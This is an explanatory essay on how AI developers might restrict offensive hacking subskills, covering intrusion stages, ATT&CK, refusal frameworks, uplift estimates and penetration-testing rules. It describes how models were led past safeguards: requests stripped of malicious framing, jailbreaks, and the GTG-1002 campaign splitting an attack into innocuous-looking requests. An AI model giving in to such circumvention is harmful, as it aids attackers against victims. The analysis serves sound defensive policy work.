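# Which offensive hacking skills AI models should restrict, and for whom

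## What are the steps of an intrusion, and what would it mean to restrict some of them?

A computer intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer or network, usually for spying, theft or sabotage. Intruders typically study a target, get in, widen their access and then take or damage what they came for. Security specialists call this sequence the intrusion lifecycle. Each step needs its own subskills. For example, a person may be good at finding flaws in a program but bad at hiding from the people who watch a network.

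Most of these subskills are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, organisations pay specialists to attack their networks before criminals do. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, can now do much of this work for defenders or attackers. In October 2026 the US research organisation MITRE added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to its public catalogue of attacks (*Updates*, 2026). The companies that build these models therefore have to decide which requests to fulfil, but they often can't do so from the text of a request alone. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a guide from the AI security company Irregular, gives the example of a question about exploiting a certain kind of memory error, which could come from a researcher doing defensive work or a state-backed group in the middle of a campaign.

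### An intrusion at a small company

Suppose that a criminal gang picks out a joinery with forty employees, a small office network and no security staff.

The gang begins with reconnaissance, which means gathering information about a target. It reads the joinery's website, looks up the staff and finds a job advertisement that mentions the product employees use to log in from home. That product has a known flaw. Its maker issued a fix months ago, but nobody at the joinery installed it. Exploitation means using such a flaw to make a system do something its owner never authorised, and the code or input that does this is called an exploit. The gang's exploit gives it control of one computer in the office.

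The gang has access to only one computer, and could lose that access if someone fixes the flaw that let it in. So it sets up another way in that will survive a restart or a fix, a step called persistence. The account it has taken over belongs to an ordinary employee and cannot open the payroll files, so the gang obtains an administrator's rights, which is called privilege escalation. With those rights it moves from the first computer to the file server, and from there to the machine that holds the backups. Specialists call this lateral movement.

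All of this activity leaves traces in the joinery's computers, which record log-ins and running programs, and an outside firm reviews those records. Detection evasion is whatever the gang does to escape notice, such as making its activity look like the office manager's and turning off some of the record-keeping. The gang also needs command and control, a channel for sending instructions to the compromised machines and receiving their responses.

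After two weeks the gang copies the customer records and the design drawings to its own computer (exfiltration). Finally, it encrypts the joinery's files and backups, making them unreadable, and demands money for the key and for keeping quiet about the records. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) lists locked systems combined with copied files among its examples of a security incident.

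Real intrusions are less orderly. Evasion and command-and-control run alongside the other steps, an intruder who already has a working password may not need an exploit, and a spy usually skips the damage at the end.

### Two maps of the lifecycle

The older of the two standard maps is the kill chain. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, took the term from US military doctrine, where it means the steps from finding a target to assessing the effects of an attack on it. The word "chain" signals that a failure at any one step interrupts the whole. The three worked at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, and they had in mind well-funded groups that attack the same organisations again and again over years. Their chain has seven phases:

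1. reconnaissance;
2. weaponization, in which the attacker packs an exploit and a remote-control program into something deliverable, such as a document;
3. delivery, which in Lockheed Martin's records for 2004 to 2010 was mostly by email attachment, website or USB stick;
4. exploitation;
5. installation of the remote-control program on the victim's machine;
6. command and control;
7. "actions on objectives", meaning whatever the intruder came to do.

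Hutchins and colleagues made the chain for defenders. They argued that conventional incident response wrongly assumed that the response should start after the break-in and that the break-in came from a fixable flaw. They plotted the seven phases against six things a defender can do, including detecting, denying and deceiving, so that an organisation could see where it had no defence. Their example follows one group through three attempts in seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and discover an exploit that nobody had seen before. In March the group gets past the measures that worked in December by changing its packaging and delivery, but it reuses the exploit and a countermeasure still stops it. By June the defenders have layers of detection and countermeasures from weaponization through to command and control. Because an attacker has to succeed at every phase and a defender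 needs to stop only one, Hutchins and colleagues concluded that attackers have no inherent advantage, contrary to the conventional wisdom of the time.

The same reasoning supports restricting AI models one subskill at a time, since an attacker who lacks one indispensable step can't complete the intrusion, but it applies only to attackers who can neither do that step themselves nor get it elsewhere. The kill chain's phases are also too coarse for deciding which subskills to restrict. Privilege escalation and detection evasion have no phase of their own, and lateral movement and exfiltration share the last phase with destruction.

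MITRE's catalogue, ATT&CK, is much more detailed. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, trace it to a 2010 research programme that used a working part of MITRE's own network as a laboratory. One team repeated the documented behaviour of known attackers, a practice called adversary emulation, and a second team tried to find them. Success was measured mainly by how well the defenders detected what real attackers were known to do. The two teams had no common vocabulary. Adam Pennington, who leads the project, recalls in MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense* that Strom's team supplied one in a spreadsheet.

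MITRE released the catalogue to the public in May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. A tactic is an attacker's immediate goal, such as stealing passwords, and a technique is a means of reaching it. The October 2026 version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks alone. Most entries are based on public incident reports, so the catalogue mostly covers what attackers have done rather than what they might do.

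ATT&CK used to have a single tactic for evading detection. The April 2026 edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records its split into Stealth, which is hiding by appearing normal, and Defense Impairment, which is breaking the security tools so that defenders cannot see or trust what is happening. The gang at the joinery did both, but a rule for AI models could treat them differently.

The table below roughly matches the steps of the joinery case to the kill chain and MITRE's current list of tactics.

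| Step | Kill chain phase | ATT&CK tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| Exploitation | Weaponization, delivery, exploitation | Resource Development, Initial Access, Execution |
| Persistence | Installation | Persistence |
| Privilege escalation | None of its own | Privilege Escalation, Credential Access |
| Lateral movement | Actions on objectives | Discovery, Lateral Movement |
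| Detection evasion | None of its own | Stealth, Defense Impairment |
| Command and control | Command and control | Command and Control |
| Exfiltration | Actions on objectives | Collection, Exfiltration |
| Final damage | Actions on objectives | Impact |

Neither map is enough to decide what a model should refuse, because neither compares the harm a technique does with its use by honest people. ATT&CK lists, for instance, running a standard Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. Intruders use this command to find out where they are on a network, but technicians also use it to repair connections.

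### Who practises these skills lawfully

Penetration testers come closest to doing what the gang did. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to find and prove weaknesses in an agreed set of systems, "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might", as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) puts it. The NCSC runs a scheme under which approved companies test government departments and critical infrastructure, and its *CHECK penetration testing* compares a test to a medical check-up that finds high blood pressure early enough to treat it. A tester at the joinery would have found the outdated log-in product, shown that it let a stranger in, and told the owner.

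A red team tests whether anyone notices an attack and responds, whereas a penetration tester looks for weaknesses. The glossary entry *red team*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a group authorised to imitate a potential attacker, in order to demonstrate what a successful attack would do and which defences work in practice. Strom and colleagues describe a red team's task as reaching the end objective without detection, so its work includes evasion.

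Incident responders establish whether an intrusion happened, gather and analyse the evidence, limit the damage, look for the root cause and get the organisation working again, as Nelson and colleagues set out. Some work for the organisation they protect, and others work under contract or are called in when needed. At the joinery, they would have to find the gang's hidden way back in before restoring anything. To do that, they would need to know persistence techniques well, but not necessarily be able to build them.

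The outside firm that watched the joinery's records depends on rules that pick out suspicious events. Writing and testing those rules is called detection engineering. *How It's Made* (2026), a study of how engineers write rules for network traffic, cites earlier findings that a minority of rules trigger most alerts and that most rules never change substantially after release. A rule that starts out poor is therefore likely to stay that way, so its author's initial understanding of the attack matters a lot.

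Vulnerability researchers look for flaws that a product's makers do not yet know about. They often produce a proof of concept, which shows that a flaw is real and reachable but may fall well short of a usable attack. The NCSC has a team of these researchers and set up an institute to commission more of this work from industry. It uses the results to press technology companies to fix the bugs, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Launches Vulnerability Research Institute to Boost UK Resilience* reported.

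### How a developer can restrict a model

The developer of an AI model has four main ways to withhold a subskill. In refusal training, the developer writes a policy and trains the model to decline requests that violate it, using examples written partly by people and partly by machines. A safety classifier is a separate AI system that inspects requests or answers and can block them, regardless of what the main model would have done. Verified access loosens these safeguards for users whose identity and work the developer has checked, through anything from simple registration to the kind of identity check that banks use. A developer can also remove material about a subskill from the training data so that the model learns less of it.

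The choice among these methods matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Classifiers and identity checks run on the developer's own service, so they do not protect downloaded copies. Refusal training remains in the downloaded parameters, but users can train it away. Gaps in what the model has learned are harder to reverse, though further training can fill them too.

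A developer can restrict a subskill to different degrees, for some or all users. Irregular sets out a scale of five responses: allow the request, allow it and monitor, allow it after some verification, refuse and monitor, or refuse without monitoring. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) suggests that future policies might also let a model explain a technique or write code for it, but forbid the model to carry it out on a live system.

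### The question

A model cannot simply help people with good intentions and refuse the rest, because it has only what they write about themselves to go on. Linder and colleagues asked three leading models to search a company's online storage for files that seemed to hold passwords, download them, and erase the activity logs. They made the request twice, once with an openly malicious introduction and once without. All three models refused the first version and complied with the second, although the requested actions were identical. An attacker could therefore get help by leaving out the malicious purpose. This is a good reason to look at what a request would accomplish, and hence at the subskill it calls on.

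A single rule for everything that resembles hacking would do that badly. A strict rule would produce over-refusal, the rejection of legitimate requests, and the joinery's owner might get no help checking the log-in product. A lax one would let models help the gang at every step. The alternative is asymmetric restriction, which applies a tighter rule to the subskills that help attackers much more than defenders and a looser one to the rest.

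We have to compare uplift, meaning what a model adds to the tools and knowledge a person already has. A gang that has a working exploit gains little from a model that writes another, and a tester with good commercial software may gain just as little from a model that scans for known flaws. Restrictions should also depend on how much defenders need a subskill, not only on how dangerous it is. A dangerous subskill may need to stay unrestricted because defenders rely on it every day, while a less dangerous one may deserve a tight rule because hardly any defender needs it.

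Some cases look easy. The experts who worked with Linder and colleagues judged that defenders quite commonly ask a model to scan their own code for well-known weaknesses so that these can be repaired, but that a legitimate user would almost never ask one to encrypt the system files of a remote Windows computer. Much of what the gang did between breaking in and locking the files is harder to classify, because red teams do it too. The question for each subskill is whether a model's help benefits attackers so much more than defenders that a tighter rule is worth the burden on defenders, and which defenders, if any, the rule should exempt.

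## How can a skill's value to defenders be weighed against its value to attackers?

Linder and colleagues rate each request on five dimensions. Two estimate harm, two estimate defensive value, and the fifth, technical complexity, affects both. They knew of no earlier framework designed for refusal decisions.

| Dimension | What it rates | Levels, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would perform by complying | None or almost none; minimal; meaningful; full or near-full automation |
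| Offensive risk | The harm that could follow if the user meant ill | Negligible; low; medium; high; critical to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that a correct answer would display | Non-expert; apprentice (1–3 years' experience); practitioner (3–10 years); expert (10 years or more) |
| Defensive benefit | How far the answer could improve the user's security | Negligible; moderate; significant; essential |
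| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users would ask for this | Extremely rare or never; quite uncommon; occasional; quite common; extremely common |

Linder and colleagues illustrate the first dimension with four requests about the same private software. Checking it for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. Searching it for well-known weaknesses makes a minimal contribution, because an attacker would still have to turn a weakness into an exploit. Writing that exploit is a meaningful contribution. A model that also finds vulnerable targets and attacks them has automated nearly the whole process. The rating depends on how much work remains for the attacker. If a request could serve several attacks, it gets the rating for the attack it would help most.

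Offensive risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm. The raters consider the kind of damage, how far it could spread, whether the victims could reverse it and whether anyone would notice in time. A low rating means limited losses for a small group. A medium rating, which roughly fits the joinery, covers substantial data breaches and major disruptions that take months to repair. The top rating covers loss of life and the collapse of essential services.

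A request's defensive benefit is moderate if it deals with one narrow weakness and essential if it protects against wide classes of attack. Even a request to carry out an attack can have defensive benefit, because the user may be testing a system.

Linder and colleagues judge a skill's offensive value by what a single response could do, because a small fraction of attacks causes most of the damage. They judge its defensive value across all users, because that value accumulates from many ordinary requests. Technical complexity counts toward both, because an expert-level answer lets an unskilled attacker or defender do something new.

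### From ratings to refusals

Specialists in cybersecurity and AI safeguards developed the dimensions through repeated argument. They wrote requests that they considered benign, dual-use or malicious, and rated them on a first set of dimensions while ignoring any stated purpose. They then looked for counterexamples, meaning pairs of requests with identical ratings that a reasonable policy might treat differently. Each one led them to add a dimension or redraw a boundary, and they dropped dimensions that failed to separate the pairs. They stopped when they found no more obvious counterexamples. This procedure is good at finding the distinctions that experts care about, but it can't show that their ratings are accurate. Linder and colleagues call the result a synthesis of expert judgment and do not claim to have measured anything.

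Linder and colleagues recommend no particular policy, but they offer three decision trees as samples. The strictest uses two dimensions and allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. They concede that this tree would block many useful requests. One is a request to review a company's domain-name settings and suggest safer ones. The experts rated it as medium risk, although it contributes almost nothing to an attack. The other two trees use all five dimensions, and both allow this request. They differ on a request to stop a monitoring system from raising alerts about traffic to certain addresses, which the more permissive tree allows and the less permissive one blocks.

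A single rating can decide whether a request is allowed. One example is a request that makes a meaningful contribution to an attack, carries medium risk, needs an apprentice's skill and has significant defensive benefit. The less permissive tree allows it if such requests are quite common among legitimate users, and refuses it if they are quite uncommon. Frequency ratings are a weak basis for this decision because Linder and colleagues describe them as highly subjective and would prefer data on actual requests. Experts who have worked in different organisations have seen different technologies and habits, and it is unclear how similar two requests must be to count as the same.

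The other ratings are less subjective, but experts still disagree about them. For example, they could not agree on whether extracting data from the Windows file that holds a network's accounts requires the skill of an apprentice or a practitioner. Linder and colleagues suggest combining several people's ratings and checking them against incident reports. A developer would also have to automate the process, because experts cannot rate every request as it arrives.

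A more serious limit is that the framework rates each request separately, so an attacker can divide a job into many requests that each contribute little. In November 2025, the AI developer Anthropic reported GTG-1002, a spying campaign that misused its Claude model. Linder and colleagues argue that no single misjudged rating explains the failure to prevent this misuse, because requests that looked minor individually could together supply decisive parts of an attack. They therefore consider their framework necessary but insufficient, and want developers to combine it with controls that assess a user's requests together.

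### Why a place on the map does not settle a refusal

Two requests in the same ATT&CK or kill chain category can differ in technical complexity and expected harm, and so deserve different answers. Refusing a whole category, such as Persistence, would be simpler but would ignore these differences. Linder and colleagues take an example from *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025). Two requests about making a program start automatically differ little except in the system they concern, but they receive different ratings for risk, complexity and frequency.

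Records of misuse also suggest that mapping activity to ATT&CK is a weak guide to risk. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched the activity of 832 accounts banned by Anthropic to ATT&CK techniques and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The number of techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its score (r = 0.27). GTG-1002 received the maximum score with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more.

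Lateral movement was a partial exception. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for all accounts, and it predicted a high score better than any other technique. An action's place in the lifecycle is therefore some indication of how dangerous it is. However, these are Anthropic's own scores for attackers it caught, and they don't show how many honest testers ask for help with lateral movement.

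### Measuring what the model adds

Technical complexity is only a rough proxy for uplift, because an expert-level answer adds little if anyone can download a tool that does the same job. Two more direct ways to measure uplift are to identify which parts of an attack require a lot of resources and to check what is already available.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind take the first approach in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They argue that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is a steep drop in the time, money or expertise needed for steps that used to demand a lot of them. They propose to track this drop as economists track inflation, by repeatedly measuring the resources needed for a "basket" of typical attacks. To assess a model, they would compare how long a step takes with and without it, how often the step succeeds,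 how much skill the user needs and how easily the attacker can repeat the step against other targets.

A bottleneck is a phase that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources. To find the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the cost of repeating 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards. The experts had to assume that a colleague of median skill would do the work without AI. They estimated the days and direct expenses for each phase of the kill chain, and commented on one another's estimates. Rodriguez and colleagues then converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year.

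Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%. Command and control averaged about 6%, and installation only 3%. On these figures, a model that halved the resources needed for weaponization would reduce the total for an average attack by 18%, whereas a model that eliminated those needed for installation would reduce it by 3%. This is a reason to concentrate restrictions on the phases that take the most resources.

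The estimates describe what is expensive for a professional at Google, but the gang at the joinery might find installation hard. The sample consists of exceptionally damaging attacks such as Stuxnet and WannaCry, and a single case can dominate an average. The average cost of "actions on objectives" was $525,000 with the SolarWinds espionage campaign included and $16,500 without it. The survey gives no separate cost for detection evasion because the kill chain has no phase for it. Bottleneck analysis also covers only the attacker's side, and a phase that is expensive for attackers can be one where defenders badly need help.

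Anthropic takes the second approach in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and combines four scores, one of which is capability gain, another name for uplift. A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores. Unreliable output also lowers the score, because an attacker still needs an expert's judgment to pick out the few correct answers.

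Anthropic's main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The same output today would represent zero gain, because every scanner now detects the flaw. Similarly, Anthropic gives the lowest rating to a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The idea has spread to the industry's association, the Frontier Model Forum, which proposed a jailbreak rating that includes capability gain, as Ferreira reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026).

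The comparison implies that any rating of a subskill will go out of date. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that capabilities considered advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice. The change can be quick. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an openly downloadable model could build complete exploits five months after Anthropic announced the first model that could.

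Uplift and harm can also change at different speeds. Irregular suggests that a model might refuse to write exploits for newly public flaws but help with older ones, which most organisations should have fixed. The joinery had not fixed its old flaw, so an exploit for it could still do great damage. But the gang could probably have found one elsewhere, so a refusal would have protected the joinery very little.

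### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose that a developer is deciding whether its model should help with one subskill. The value of allowing it is

D·b·u − A·h·v

The first term is the gain to defenders, where D is the number of legitimate requests, b is the benefit of fulfilling one, and u is the share of that benefit that users could not have obtained elsewhere. The second term is the loss to victims, where A is the number of malicious requests, h is the harm from each, and v is the share of that harm that attackers could not have caused with help from elsewhere.

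Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 10,000 legitimate requests worth $50 each, with u = 0.5, and 20 malicious requests that each lead to $200,000 of harm. Defenders then gain $250,000. If v = 0.05, the added harm is $200,000, and allowing the subskill produces a net gain of $50,000. If v = 0.5, the added harm is $2 million, and allowing it produces a net loss of $1,750,000. The break-even point is v = 0.0625, so a small error in estimating what attackers can get elsewhere would reverse the decision.

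The developer could also check users before helping them. If the check passes 80% of legitimate requests and 5% of malicious ones, then at v = 0.5 it preserves $200,000 of the defenders' gain and lets through $100,000 of harm. Its net value is $100,000, compared with zero for a ban.

| Share of harm that depends on the model (v) | Allow everyone | Check users first | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +$50,000 | +$190,000 | $0 |
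| 0.5 | −$1,750,000 | +$100,000 | $0 |
| 1 | −$3,750,000 | $0 | $0 |

With these numbers, a ban is never better than the check, but it would be if fewer defenders needed the subskill. With 1,000 legitimate requests instead of 10,000, the check at v = 0.5 would lose $80,000, so the developer should refuse everyone. Under asymmetric restriction, a ban therefore suits subskills that defenders seldom need, and a check suits those they need often but that are too dangerous to offer to everyone.

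However, small changes in these assumptions could erase the check's $100,000 advantage. Five per cent of 20 malicious requests is one request. If two got through, or if the check cost $10 per legitimate request, the gain would disappear. Harm from cyberattacks is also very uneven, so the assumed $4 million could come from one disastrous attack, with the other 19 failing. At v = 0.5, the check would then have a 95% chance of gaining $200,000 and a 5% chance of losing $1.8 million. The expected gain is still $100,000, but a cautious developer might prefer the ban.

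Nobody has measured most of these inputs for any subskill. Developers can count requests, but they can't reliably tell which are legitimate, so D and A are both uncertain. The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied are only some of the accounts Anthropic caught. Nobody has assigned a value to b. Harm is hard to establish even after an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that companies may overstate their losses, because revenue may have moved elsewhere, and that estimates may understate the damage to supply chains.

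The largest gap concerns u and v. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline for such comparisons an open question. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks uplift down by ATT&CK tactic, but it draws on estimates by people and language models. A developer also can't assume that u and v are equal, because a tester may have a licence for commercial software that a criminal can't easily buy, while a criminal can use stolen tools that a tester isn't allowed to use.

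Developers can't use the calculation to decide what to do until someone fills these gaps, but it shows which facts would matter most (in this example, v).

### Explaining, building and executing

The inputs also depend on what the user wants the model to do. A model can explain a technique, build something that performs it (such as a script or an exploit), or execute it on a live system. At the joinery, an incident responder might need only explanations, while a detection engineer might also want the model to build a harmless sample to test a detection rule. Few people other than testers and intruders would want a model to install a hidden way into a computer.

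A request for code can get the same ratings on the five dimensions as a request to carry out the action, so Linder and colleagues suggest execution as a possible sixth dimension.

Explanations usually help attackers the least. Irregular considers the risk from basic techniques low, up to roughly undergraduate level, because people can easily find them elsewhere. For dual-use techniques above some level of complexity, it recommends that developers verify the user. A model that builds attack tools can supply scarce expertise, and weaponization was the most common bottleneck in the DeepMind survey. A model that executes attacks also saves labour, so one person can attack more targets. Rodriguez and colleagues call the help with expertise "capability uplift" and the saving in labour "throughput uplift".

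Guru and colleagues found that 560 of the 832 banned accounts used Claude to develop malicious software, more than ten times as many as used it for lateral movement. The accounts with the highest risk scores used it both to prepare attacks and to act inside victims' networks. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people set the direction and ordered the final removal of data, while the model ran commands and decided what to probe next. This suggests that execution deserves the tightest rule, though the evidence is a little circular because the risk score gives extra points for tools that let a model automate actions.

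A ban on execution would also leave a gap, because an attacker who has obtained working code can run it by hand, losing speed and scale but keeping the capability. If attackers mainly lack the expertise for a subskill, the restriction therefore has to cover building too. If they mainly lack labour, restricting execution may be enough, and defenders could still get explanations and test samples. Execution also gives the developer a target to check. A request to explain lateral movement need not mention one, but a request to act on a network has to identify it, so the developer can ask for proof that the network's owner has agreed.

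## What work do testers and defenders do, and what do their rules forbid?

Professional testers get the owner's agreement before they touch a network. Without it, most of what they do would be a crime. The agreement usually comes with rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) defines as the detailed guidelines and constraints on how a security test will run. These rules are good evidence of what defenders need from an AI model, because they show which attacker skills organisations will pay someone to use against them and which they forbid even to trusted professionals. How much of an intrusion the rules permit varies a lot between an ordinary penetration test, a threat-led exercise at a bank, a bug bounty and a detection engineer's experiment on a spare machine.

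### The ordinary penetration test

NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, the client's management approves the test, but no testing takes place. During discovery, the testers collect information about the client's machines, software and employees, and compare it with databases of known flaws. During the attack, they try to exploit those flaws, which can confirm what a vulnerability scanner reports only as a possible flaw. After each success, they return to discovery because they can now see more of the network. They may then gain higher privileges, install tools and move to other machines to find out how far an intruder could get.

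An ordinary test can therefore cover most of the lifecycle and involve some evasion. NIST lists knowledge of how to evade detection among a penetration tester's minimum skills. It also suggests that testers who scan a network from outside use existing stealth techniques, partly because the results help the client tune its detection systems.

NIST's template for rules of engagement has an "exclude list" of systems the testers must leave alone. It also covers when to halt the test, which files the testers may install or change, and what they must do with them afterwards. The leader of the test team and the client's senior managers sign it. A test can be designed to stop before any action that would cause damage. Because tests are expensive and risky, NIST thinks one a year may be enough, with cheaper scans in between.

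The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) has more detailed rules for what happens after a break-in. A group of practitioners began it in 2009 after a discussion about whether penetration testing had much value, according to PTES's *FAQ*. The rules in PTES's *Post Exploitation* restrict several of the things that the gang did at the joinery:

- Testers may not delete or alter activity logs unless the contract specifically allows it, and they must back up the logs first.
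- They need written consent for any means of keeping access that could disrupt a system or be hard to remove without downtime. It must also require a login or connect only to a machine they control, so that a stranger can't use it.
- If the law regulates the data they reach, they may not copy it to their own systems. They show proof of access instead, such as a count of the records.
- They record every change, reverse it where possible, and destroy the data they gathered once the client has accepted the final report.

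A tester who reached the joinery's customer records could thus prove the point with a number, while the gang needed the records themselves.

PTES also forbids testers from sharing data with third parties without the client's consent. On a plain reading, this includes pasting a client's files into a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, so testers have a reason to run an open-weight model on their own machines instead.

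Some acts are allowed only within limits. The testing company Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing* lets testers try common passwords across a client's accounts, but only once per account per hour, presumably to avoid locking employees out. Other acts need separate discussion. PTES's agenda for the talks before a test includes denial-of-service testing, which means trying to make a system stop responding, and the stories testers may tell to deceive staff.

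### Threat-led exercises at banks

Financial regulators want a harder test, called threat-led penetration testing, for institutions whose failure would cause widespread harm. One team studies who would plausibly attack a particular bank and how, and a red team then imitates those attackers. The Bank of England has run its programme, CBEST, since 2014. The European Central Bank has a similar framework called TIBER-EU, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires some firms to undergo these tests.

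The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed DORA rules. They apply to, among others, systemically important banks, clearing houses, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. The authorities can exempt a firm whose risk doesn't justify a test. Firms subject to the requirement must undergo a test at least every three years, as Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reported. In the UK, the regulator can request a test as part of normal supervision or after an incident, and a firm can ask for one itself, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*.

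Testers need the owner's permission even when a regulator requests the test. Under both systems, a small group inside the firm hires the testers, manages the risks and can halt the work. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* requires the testers to have permission for every system in scope, so they do not break the Computer Misuse Act, the UK's law against hacking.

Nobody tells the employees who defend the network about the test. The European Commission's reason is that employees who knew would be more alert than usual, which would distort the result. The testers therefore have to avoid detection for as long as a real intruder would. They work on live systems for at least 12 weeks.

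The Commission expects testers to use a range of techniques, including reconnaissance, exploitation, moving between systems and reaching agreed data. Its list doesn't mention persistence or command and control, but its clean-up rules imply that testers use both. Testers must shut down their command-and-control channels, remove backdoors and other malware, and have kill switches tied to the agreed scope and dates. So almost everything the gang did at the joinery before the final damage is normal work for a red team at a bank.

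The strictest rules forbid causing damage. The Commission bans unauthorised destruction of equipment, uncontrolled changes to data, deliberate disruption of critical functions, and attacks on systems outside the agreed scope. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) also bans blackmail and threatening or bribing employees. But the ECB wants each test to include at least three attack scenarios, which together must cover loss of service, corrupted data and leaked information. Testers therefore have to show that they could stop a bank's payments without actually stopping them. CBEST allows a firm to make its testers stop once they are in a position to launch a destructive attack, though the Bank of England concedes that this has less impact than a full test. The Bank also notes that a test may exclude physical attacks and large denial-of-service attacks.

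When testers get stuck, the firm can give them an account, some information or access to an internal network so they can continue. The regulators call this a leg-up. The ECB's reason is that real attackers may have months to prepare and no legal or moral limits, while knowledge of a bank's internal network is particularly hard to obtain lawfully.

Leg-ups matter for AI restrictions because they give testers an alternative that criminals lack. If a model refuses to help a red team break into the first machine, the bank can let the team in, though the test becomes less realistic. But the ECB says that a leg-up should not consist of turning off security controls, so a red team that can't get past the bank's monitoring can't ask the bank to disable it. A refusal to help with evading detection may therefore hinder the team more than a refusal to help with entry. This reasoning doesn't apply to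 a test whose whole purpose is to find a way in.

### Bug bounties

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who finds and reports a flaw. The organisation publishes a policy that lists the systems people may test and the methods they may use, and it typically promises not to take legal action against those who comply. The policy is the authorisation, so the organisation may not know who is testing its systems until a report arrives.

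Bounty hunters carry out reconnaissance, look for flaws and exploit them only far enough to prove they are real. Bounty policies commonly exclude denial of service, deceiving employees, physical entry and accessing other customers' data. Vulnerability disclosure policies, which invite reports without necessarily paying for them, set similar limits. Under the template that the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued to federal agencies in 2020, researchers may use an exploit only as far as needed to confirm a flaw, and may not copy data, keep access or move on to other systems.

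A bounty hunter who follows such a policy does not need lateral movement or a hidden way back in, so it would be hard to justify a request for either against a company's live systems by citing its bounty. But many bounty hunters work alone and have no contract with a client. A rule that allowed help with exploitation only under such a contract would exclude them from work that the organisation has openly invited.

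### Emulation libraries and the detection engineer's cycle

A company's own security team can do adversary emulation on a small scale, repeating one known technique on one of the company's machines in a few minutes, with permission from whoever runs that machine. Atomic Red Team, started by the security company Red Canary, is a free public collection of small tests, each matched to an ATT&CK technique and often with a way to undo its effects. Caldera, a free program from MITRE, can run a series of techniques automatically, so defenders see a sequence rather than a single event.

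These libraries mostly cover what an intruder does from the break-in onwards, because earlier steps leave few traces in the defender's records. Good practice is to run the tests on isolated machines, use dummy files for anything destructive, and clean up afterwards. Because the tests are free, a model's help matters most when a technique has no public test or an engineer needs to adapt a test to unusual software.

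Detection engineers use such tests in a repeating cycle. Suppose the outside firm that watches the joinery's records wants to catch intruders who set up a way to get back in.

The engineer first chooses a behaviour that real attackers are known to use, perhaps from ATT&CK or a recent incident report. In this case, the intruder sets a program to start whenever the computer does. The engineer then reproduces this on a test machine with a program that does nothing except start. Detection depends on the change to the computer's settings, so the program doesn't need to be malicious.

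Next, the engineer looks at what the test left in the records. Sometimes it left nothing, because the computer was never set to record that kind of change. No rule can work until the firm changes its customers' settings. If the change appears, the engineer writes a rule to detect it.

Testing the rule is often harder than writing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary software makes 2,000 such changes a day across all the firm's customers, and a real intruder makes one a month. A rule that reports every change would produce about 60,000 false alarms for each intrusion. If excluding programs from known makers removes 99% of the false alarms, about 20 a day remain, which a few people could check.

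The exclusion also creates a gap, because a rule that ignores trusted applications could miss malicious code loaded through one. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) lists this technique as an example of persistence. The engineer therefore has to try variations of the behaviour, see which ones escape the rule, and revise the rule. This requires understanding how attackers avoid detection, though whether it requires new ways of avoiding detection is a separate question.

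After a threat-led exercise, the Commission requires the red team and the defenders to review the attack together, comparing what the red team did with what the defenders saw. They then discuss or try out alternative attacks, a joint exercise known as purple teaming. The defenders learn which of the red team's actions left no trace and which left traces that nobody noticed.

The table below shows which steps each kind of work usually includes. Individual contracts and policies differ.

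| Step | Penetration test | Threat-led exercise | Bug bounty | Detection engineer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Seldom |
| Exploitation | Yes | Yes, or the firm grants access | Only to prove a flaw | Known techniques |
| Persistence | With consent if it could cause disruption | Yes, removed afterwards | No | Known techniques |
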